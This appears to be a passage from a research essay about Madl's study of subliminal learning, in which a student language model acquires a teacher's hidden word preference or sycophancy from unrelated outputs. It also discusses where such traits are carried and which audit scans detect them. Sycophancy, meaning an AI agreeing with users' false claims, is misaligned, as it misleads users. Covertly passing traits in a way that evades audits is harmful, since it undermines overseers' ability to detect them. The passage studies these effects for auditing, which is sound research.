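In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's apparently unrelated output. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, asked what carries the trait across. A carrier is again a component whose removal or replacement eliminates the effect, but Madl also requires that the intervention leave openly trained behaviour intact. Madl explicitly does not claim that the carrier stores the trait.

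In one experiment, Madl trained a teacher to favour a particular word, such as "seven". The student learned to match the teacher's predictions on random text, but "seven" never counted in the training score. In Pythia-410M, the student's probability of producing "seven" on neutral prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5.

Madl traced this to the output matrix, which has one row for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the final activation, so the scores of tokens with similar rows rise together. Say the row for "eight" is (1, 0) and the row for "seven" is (0.8, 0.6). If training moves the final activation by (3, 0) to make "eight" more likely, the score for "seven" also rises by 2.4. Removing the overlap changes the row for "seven" to (0, 0.6), so its score no longer rises.

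When Madl removed this kind of overlap from the real matrix, the student's probability of "seven" fell below 0.001. Removing an equal number of random directions from the row had no effect. The edit also shortens the row, which could by itself make the word less likely, so Madl left the row unedited in a second test and trained a new student on data that gave extra probability only to the neighbouring words. The student's probability of the unmentioned word rose to 0.07 or 0.13, depending on the dose, compared with at most 0.0002 when random words got the extra probability. This is strong evidence that the word preference depends on the overlap.

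Sycophancy had a different carrier from the word preference. Madl measured it as the tendency to agree with a user's false claims more than with true ones, and excluded words such as "yes" and "wrong" from the student's training score. A Gemma-3-1B student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. Also excluding the neighbouring words lowered this only to 59%, whereas the same step had cut the word preference from 0.49 to 0.03.

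To locate the sycophancy, Madl recombined parts of the student and the original model. The student's body (all the weights except the output matrix) kept the full effect when joined to the original output matrix, while the original body showed almost none when joined to the student's output matrix. As a control, Madl wrote a word preference directly into another model's output matrix, and the result reversed, so the method can detect a trait in either part. But the body is nearly the whole model, so this barely narrows down the location.

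The word preference could be said to live in the student's body, in the output matrix or in a single direction, depending on how location is defined. Madl froze the output matrix during training and the student acquired the preference anyway, so the body must have stored the change. In the recombination test, the student's body with the original output matrix also kept most of the preference. Removal points instead to the overlap in the output matrix, which training didn't need to alter. A single direction in the final activation accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how much different words' scores rose.

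### Whether to call it a location

The best argument for using "location" in this removal-based sense is that it can predict more than the result of the removal. The overlap between words is similar in separately trained models, so a word preference carried by that overlap should transfer between them. Madl found that it did, with an average probability of 0.58 in a student built from an independently trained model. In a small image classifier where the carrier was in the body, transfer failed when the teacher and student had different starting weights.

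Location also predicted which safety checks would work. A scan for words whose probability had risen unusually found the hidden word among its top five candidates in all 32 students tested from each of two model families. The scan also flagged words in the sycophantic student, but removing their overlap left the sycophancy unchanged. Knowing this would help someone find or remove a trait, even if they didn't know which weights store it.

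The argument against the word is that people expect to be able to edit a thing where it is located. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this expectation for factual knowledge. It found that causal tracing, which restores activations to see which ones bring back a fact, did not show which layer to edit. Edits often succeeded at layers where the fact wasn't stored, probably because a change in one layer can override information in another. Nadaf had the opposite problem with his misalignment subspace, which mattered in the activations but gave no useful target for the weight edits he tried.

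The effect of intervening at a location can also change during training, although the word "location" suggests something permanent. In the Pythia-160M experiment, replacing the activation at the second mention of the repeated name raised the correct name's lead by 0.953 in the early model and lowered it by 4.123 in the mature model. Random vectors had almost the same effects, so the experiment showed that this position mattered at both stages, but not what the model represented there.

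Madl's use of "location" is reasonable because the definition comes with a removal test and a warning about storage. For the medical model, a clearer claim would be that harmful advice on these questions passes through direction d at layer 20. That claim is testable by experiment and leaves open which weights learned to produce the advice.
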